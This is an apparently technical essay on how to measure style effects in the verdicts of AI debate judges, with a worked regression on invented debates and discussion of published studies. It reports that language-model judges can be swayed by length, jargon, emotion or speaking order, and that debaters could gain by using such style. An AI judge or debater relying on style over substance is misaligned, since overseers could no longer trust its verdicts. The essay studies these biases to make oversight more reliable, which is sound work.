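A judge may change its verdict after any rewording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (*Compared to What?*, 2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. They therefore recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant.

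Equal numbers of changed verdicts do not rule out an effect, though, because the direction of the changes matters. Suppose adding jargon to one side changes 15 verdicts out of 100, 13 toward that side and 2 away from it, while a paraphrase changes 14, with 7 in each direction. The totals are almost the same, but jargon gained the side a net 11 verdicts and the paraphrase gained it none. Yang and colleagues include a signed regression for this reason, and it detected a clear gender bias in a test of predicting people's occupations from their biographies.

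A study of debate verdicts could use double rewriting to remove the average effect of the rewriter's habits, and paraphrases to measure how much verdicts vary when nothing important has changed.

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) used GPT-4o to make arguments more or less emotional, including passages from British and German parliamentary debates. Raters gave the rewrites 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the content, where 4 allowed minor differences in detail. People then compared each version with a different argument for the same position. Comparing a passage directly with its own rewrite might have prompted them to apply their beliefs about whether emotion should count.

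People kept the same preference in roughly 54% to 62% of cases. Emotion cannot explain all the changes in the other cases, since some people would probably have changed their minds after a neutral paraphrase, which the study did not include. In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument about eight percentage points more often than it hurt. In a set of German arguments on subjects such as health and law, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Because the direction of the effect varies, researchers cannot measure the effect of emotional language once and subtract it from every debate.

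Eleven language models showed a similar overall pattern but often differed from people on individual arguments, so a model's response to a rewrite poorly predicts how a particular human verdict would change.

### Thirty versions of the same abstract

Another approach is to write several new texts from the same content. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) did this for papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model extracted the methods and results from each paper and wrote 30 abstracts from them in the styles of different characters, such as a sleep-deprived PhD student. Each abstract had to be within 15 words of the original's length. GPT-4o then picked which of two abstracts made stronger claims, and a Bradley–Terry model turned its choices into scores for rhetorical strength. On 69 pairs that people also judged,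 GPT-4o agreed with the human majority 88.4% of the time.

Impressive results can justify bold claims, so counting bold words would confuse a paper's style with its substance. Here, the original abstract scores high only if it is bolder than other abstracts written from the same results. This still compares a human text with machine-written ones, and two-thirds of the characters wrote more boldly than the human authors. That matters little for ranking the papers, because every original is compared with abstracts by the same 30 characters.

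Across 8,485 papers, rhetorical strength had almost no correlation with reviewers' scores. One extra point of rhetorical strength was associated with about 25 more citations, after controlling for reviewers' scores, subfield and year. This does not show that bold writing causes more citations, since well-known research groups might both write more boldly and attract more readers. To measure the effect on readers, researchers would have to show them different versions of the same text. In AI debate, they could generate many versions of a speech from one list of claims and quotes, then ask the judge for a verdict on each.

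### The opponent's reply

Movie reviews and abstracts stand alone, but a debate speech usually gets an answer. If a researcher rewrites the first speech and leaves the reply unchanged, the opponent may quote a deleted phrase or object to a tone that the speaker no longer uses. The judge may hold this mismatch against either side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes a similar problem with speaking order. When debaters spoke in turn, swapping the two speeches in a round would have made the exchange incoherent, because the second speech answered the first.

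The alternative is to have the opponent write a new reply to the rewritten speech. The new reply may contain a better argument or a different quote, either by chance or because of the new wording. The verdict could then depend on these uncontrolled changes in the reply as well as the controlled change in the speech.

The two designs also measure different effects. For example, adding jargon might raise a speaker's chance of winning from 50% to 58% when the reply stays the same, but only to 52% when the opponent can point out that the jargon adds nothing. The 8-point rise measures the judge's reaction to jargon, while the 2-point rise measures what a debater would gain from using it, which matters more for training. Liu and colleagues' detective debates kept the opponent's speeches unchanged, so they provide only the first kind of estimate.

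Double rewriting can also help when the opponent writes new replies. The researcher would have the opponent answer each rewrite several times and compare the average verdicts. Both sets of debates would then contain new replies, and collecting more of them would reduce differences due to chance. Any remaining difference would include the opponent's reaction to the feature, as it should for the second question.

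For the first question, the simplest method is to rewrite a speech that nobody answers. In debates like Carro and colleagues', where both sides write at the same time, a researcher could rewrite either side's final speech without creating a mismatch, because the opponent's final speech does not reply to it. Changing a first-round speech would still affect everything after it. The result would therefore apply only to style in final speeches, which judges read after seeing most of the evidence.

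## Applying style control to debate verdicts: a worked example

Most questions on Chatbot Arena have no agreed answer, so a style-control regression there cannot include a term for which model was right. Debate experiments often use questions whose answers the researchers know, which makes this model possible:

log-odds that A wins = α + θc + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

The correctness term c is +1 if side A defends the right answer and −1 if side B does, and θ is its weight. The position term α is A's advantage from speaking first. Each z is the difference between the sides in one surface feature, and each γ is the style coefficient for that feature. An analyst can scale the differences as Li and colleagues do. If different AI systems debate each other, the model must also include a strength for each system, but these strengths cancel when copies of the same system argue both sides.

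We can also write the model in terms of the side with the right answer. The log-odds of a correct verdict are then θ, plus γ times that side's lead in each feature, plus or minus α for position. So θ is the log-odds of a correct verdict when the two sides have the same style and position gives neither an advantage.

### Two hundred debates

Suppose a judge gives one verdict in each of 200 invented debates. One side always writes more than the other, and speaking order makes no difference, so α is 0.

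| | Debates | Longer side wins | Shorter side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer side is correct | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| Longer side is wrong | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| All debates | 200 | 120 | 80 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the length term be +1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. With length as the only predictor, its coefficient is the log-odds that the longer side wins, ln(120/80) = 0.41.

With correctness in the model, the two terms add up when the longer side is correct and work against each other when it is wrong:

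- γ + θ = ln(90/30) = 1.10
- γ − θ = ln(30/50) = −0.51

Half the sum of the two results gives γ = 0.29, and half the difference gives θ = 0.80. The length coefficient falls because the longer side was correct in 60% of the debates, so part of the apparent effect of length reflects correctness. The model reproduces both win rates exactly, but it uses two coefficients to fit two numbers, so the exact fit is not evidence that the model is right.

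The drop from 0.41 to 0.29 does not measure the confounding exactly. *Rothman diagrams* (2023), a paper on causal inference in epidemiology, explains that such a change can also come from effects that differ between groups or from noncollapsibility. Noncollapsibility means that odds ratios can change when another predictor is added to the model, even without confounding.

Confounding and noncollapsibility both affect the length coefficient. If the longer side had been correct in exactly half of the debates, it would have won (75% + 37.5%)/2, or about 56% of them, and the coefficient for length alone would have been 0.25. Removing the confounding therefore lowers the longer side's win rate from 60% to 56% and the coefficient from 0.41 to 0.25. Adding correctness to the model then raises the coefficient to 0.29 because of noncollapsibility.

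### Several answers to "how much"

The same 200 verdicts give several measures of how much length matters:

| Measure | Length | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, alone in the model | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Coefficient, both in the model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| McFadden's R², alone in the model | 0.029 | 0.119 |
| McFadden's R², added last | 0.013 | 0.102 |
| McFadden's R², averaged over both orders | 0.021 | 0.111 |

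The coefficients measure how much the odds of winning differ between debates. Both predictors here take only the values +1 and −1, so we can compare their coefficients directly. The coefficient for being longer (0.29) is a little over a third of the coefficient for being right (0.80). If length were measured in hundreds of words, the ratio would depend on that unit.

McFadden's R² is based on the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual verdicts. The log-likelihood is −138.6 for a model that treats every debate as a coin toss and −120.4 for the model with both predictors, so McFadden's R² is 1 − 120.4/138.6 = 0.131. A value of 1 would require predicting every verdict with certainty, which is impossible if the judge is partly random. If the right answer had a 70% chance of winning each debate, even a perfect model would reach only about 0.119 in a large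 sample. The remaining 0.869 therefore does not measure how much undiscovered features could explain.

Length adds 0.029 to the model's fit if it enters first and 0.013 if it enters after correctness. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, note that there is no unique way to measure a variable's importance. They recommend Shapley values, which average a predictor's contribution over every order of entry. Two predictors can enter in two orders, so length gets (0.029 + 0.013)/2 = 0.021, or 16% of the total fit. Ten features would require fitting 1,024 models, one for each set of features.

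Acemoglu and colleagues show that the shares are easy to interpret only if the measure of fit starts at zero, never falls when a predictor is added, and has a maximum of one. For yes-or-no outcomes, their preferred measure equals McFadden's R². The shares then add up to the total, but this does not make them causal. Length and correctness overlap by about 0.016, and the Shapley method gives half of that to each. Length would get its half even if the judge cared only about correctness and the overlap existed because correct debaters wrote more.

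The shares also depend on how the analyst divides up style. Adding an identical copy of the length feature raises length's total share from 0.021 to 0.024, although the copy adds no information. Lists, headers and bold type could inflate style's share in a similar way because they tend to occur together. Overlap also makes the separate coefficients less precise. If length and lists have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is roughly 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. An analyst can avoid much of this by treating all the style features as one group and reporting the group's share.

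A more useful measure may be how many verdicts would change if both sides wrote equally long speeches. If the coefficients are causal, the correct side would then win 69% of the time. The longer side would lose about 7 of its 90 wins in debates where it was correct and 5 of its 30 wins where it was wrong, so about 12 verdicts would flip. The model with length alone predicts 20. Correct verdicts would fall only from 140 to about 138, because length had helped the correct side slightly more often than it hurt it. If the two sides swapped lengths instead, 25 verdicts would flip. These figures exclude verdicts that would change anyway if an inconsistent judge read the same debate twice.

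A p-value depends on the number of debates as well as the size of the effect. The likelihood-ratio test compares the fit with and without length, and its p-value is about .005 when length is the only predictor and .06 when correctness is also in the model. Length may still make a difference in the second case, since the 95% confidence interval for γ runs from about −0.01 to 0.60. With 400 debates in the same proportions, γ would still be 0.29, but the p-value would be .008.

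### Being right and arguing well

The variable c records only which answer is true, which the judge cannot see, so θ and γ are not simply the effects of substance and style. In the causal model that Pryzant and colleagues propose, readers decide based on the properties they perceive in a text. In a debate, the truth can affect the verdict only through what the debaters write or what the judge already knows.

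The judge's own knowledge can account for much of θ. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim. Judges were right 63.2% of the time before the debate and 70.1% afterward, which in log-odds is 0.54 and 0.85. In a regression on the final verdicts alone, all of the 0.85 would appear to come from the debates, though 0.54 was there before the judges read them. Adding the judge's first answer to the model would help separate the effect of the debate from what the judge already knew.

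Correctness is also a poor measure of how well a debater argued. In most of the wrong debate verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined, the side with the right answer had chosen its quotes badly. The length coefficient can therefore still be confounded after we control for correctness. Suppose the judge in our example ignores length, and the side with the stronger arguments wins 75% of the time. The longer side has the stronger arguments in all 120 debates where it is correct, and in 20 of the 80 where it is wrong. It then wins 90 debates in the first group and 30 in the second: 15 of the 20 where its arguments are stronger and 15 of the 60 where they are weaker. These counts match the table we started with, so the regression gives length a coefficient of 0.29 even though adding words would not help a debater win.

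Suttle and Lillis (2026) encountered a similar problem with legal arguments in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They had language models write arguments for each side of 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, then had other models decide the cases. Submissions that relied mainly on a law's purpose did worse than those that relied mainly on its text (coefficient −0.44). Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may argue from purpose when they have nothing better, in which case the weak position explains both the choice of argument and the loss.

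One way to control for argument quality is to rate the arguments and include the ratings in the model. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that hidden properties of a text need a measurement model, and a good one is hard to find for argument quality. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. If ratings are this noisy, controlling for them removes only a small part of the confounding.

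### Controls that remove substance

Adding more controls can also make the analysis worse. Suppose the side with more verified quotes wins 80% of the time, whichever answer it defends, and the correct side has more quotes in 160 of 200 debates. The correct side wins 128 of those and 8 of the other 40, so the judge is right 68% of the time and θ is 0.75. If we add the difference in quotes as a surface feature, its coefficient is 1.39 and θ falls to zero. The judge then appears indifferent to the truth and swayed entirely by style, but it may have been following the evidence in the quotes. The regression cannot distinguish these two explanations, so an analyst should report θ with and without quotes in the model, and read some of the debates.

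A more ambitious approach is to control for the whole text, using a language model's numerical representation of it. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows why this can fail. To measure the effect of jargon, we need debates that are alike in other ways but differ in which side uses it. A representation of the full text includes the jargon, so it may reveal which side uses it, leaving no comparable debates.

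They prove a limit on how many comparable texts there can be. If the best possible classifier predicts the feature from the controls with error rate R, then at most R/a of the texts can have a probability of the feature, given the controls, between a and 1 − a. For example, if the controls predict which side uses more jargon with 2% error, at most 0.02/0.1, or 20%, of the debates can have a probability between 10% and 90%. The estimate would then depend heavily on those debates or on the model's assumptions about the rest.

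Neubrander and colleagues recommend removing the words that define the feature before computing the representation. In their simulations, this left more comparable texts and made the estimates less biased. This approach suits jargon, because an analyst can list the terms. Length is harder to remove because it doesn't depend on particular words. Erasing everything that predicts the feature would not work, because that includes the confounders the analyst needs to control for.

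A cruder description of the text brings back the original problem. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which rich representations destroy the variation in the feature and weak ones leave out confounders. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* proposes a robustness value for judging how serious the omissions might be. This value is the estimated effect divided by a quantity that grows when the model predicts the outcome poorly or when comparable texts are scarce. The higher the value, the more the omitted parts of the text would have to explain before the effect could change sign. For debate verdicts, this value would be worth calculating for several descriptions of the transcripts, from a few counts to a full representation.

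### A regression on real debate judgments

Rahman and colleagues also fitted logistic regressions to their judges' answers, predicting whether a judge was right mainly from whether the judge held mainstream or skeptical views. In terms of our model, they asked whether θ depends on the judge. Both sides face the same judge, so a judge's views cannot favor side A by themselves, but they can change how likely the judge is to choose the right answer.

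The table compares the odds of a correct answer for mainstream judges with those for skeptical ones:

| Procedure | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Odds ratio from the raw accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.70 | 0.42 to 1.10 | 0.71 |
| Debate | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.71 | 1.11 |

The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows that the controls made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that debate makes the two groups perform equally well. But a direct test of whether the odds ratio differs between the procedures gave a ratio of 1.55, with an interval from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = .13), so chance could explain the difference. That test is a better comparison than the two separate regressions, because they had different controls. The consultancy model included political stance, and the debate model replaced it with whether the judge lived in a city, a suburb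 or the country.

None of these regressions includes a feature of the transcripts, so they cannot show whether style influenced anyone. The researchers had two language models rate the persuasion strategies in each transcript, and found that citing conflicting evidence was the most common. The next step would be to rate each debater separately and add the differences in ratings to the regressions alongside correctness.

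Each person judged several claims, so the regressions include a random effect that gives every judge a separate baseline. They include no random effect for claims. The 448 debates drew on 121 claims, so one especially misleading claim could have produced several wrong answers.

Our invented example has the same weakness if the 200 verdicts come from 50 debates with four judges each. If verdicts on the same debate have a correlation of 0.2, as in the rough calculation for Liu and colleagues' experiment, we divide the likelihood-ratio statistic by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. The p-value for length rises from .005 to about .025 when length is the only predictor, and from .06 to about .14 when the model also includes correctness. An analyst can account for this correlation by adding a random effect for each debate, or by resampling debates with all their verdicts when calculating confidence intervals.

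### Coefficients for one judge

A coefficient estimated for one judge may even have the wrong sign for another. Suttle and Lillis gave the same legal arguments to 20 judges, which were language models with different reasoning settings, and fitted a separate regression for each to test whether advocates who made more arguments were more likely to win. Each extra argument was associated with 39% higher odds of winning for Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on (a coefficient of 0.332), but 21% lower odds for Gemini 3 Pro with a small reasoning budget (−0.234). The average of the 20 coefficients is about 0.11, which doesn't describe either judge.

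These coefficients are rough because the arguments are hard to count. Two human annotators agreed on the number in only one of 50 submissions, and the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count the rest. But all the judges read the same submissions with the same counts, so counting errors are unlikely to explain why the sign differs between judges.

The position term can also be misleading. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties, between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the 58% rate, which is about what coin tosses would produce. Its α would still be close to zero, because it chose the party presented first 51% of the time. A position term detects only a consistent lean toward the party presented first or second, so researchers also need to present the same debate in both orders.

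Judges who rank speeches similarly can still have different coefficients. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) compared 23 language models with people who had scored 631 opening speeches from 1 to 5. The larger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to speeches written by older AI systems. Qwen-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4 points, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2 about 1.5, nearly two points less than people did. The model's gap between the two kinds of speech was therefore much wider.

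If a judge is simply more decisive in this way, all its coefficients grow by the same factor. Doubling both coefficients in our example would raise accuracy at equal length from 69% to 83%, and if we compared only γ, we would conclude that the judge had become twice as biased toward length. The ratio of γ to θ would still be 0.37, so it is a better basis for comparing judges. We cannot calculate that ratio from Sternlicht and colleagues' data, because their speeches had no opponent and the motions had no known right answer. Researchers would have to estimate it from each judge's verdicts on the same set of debates.
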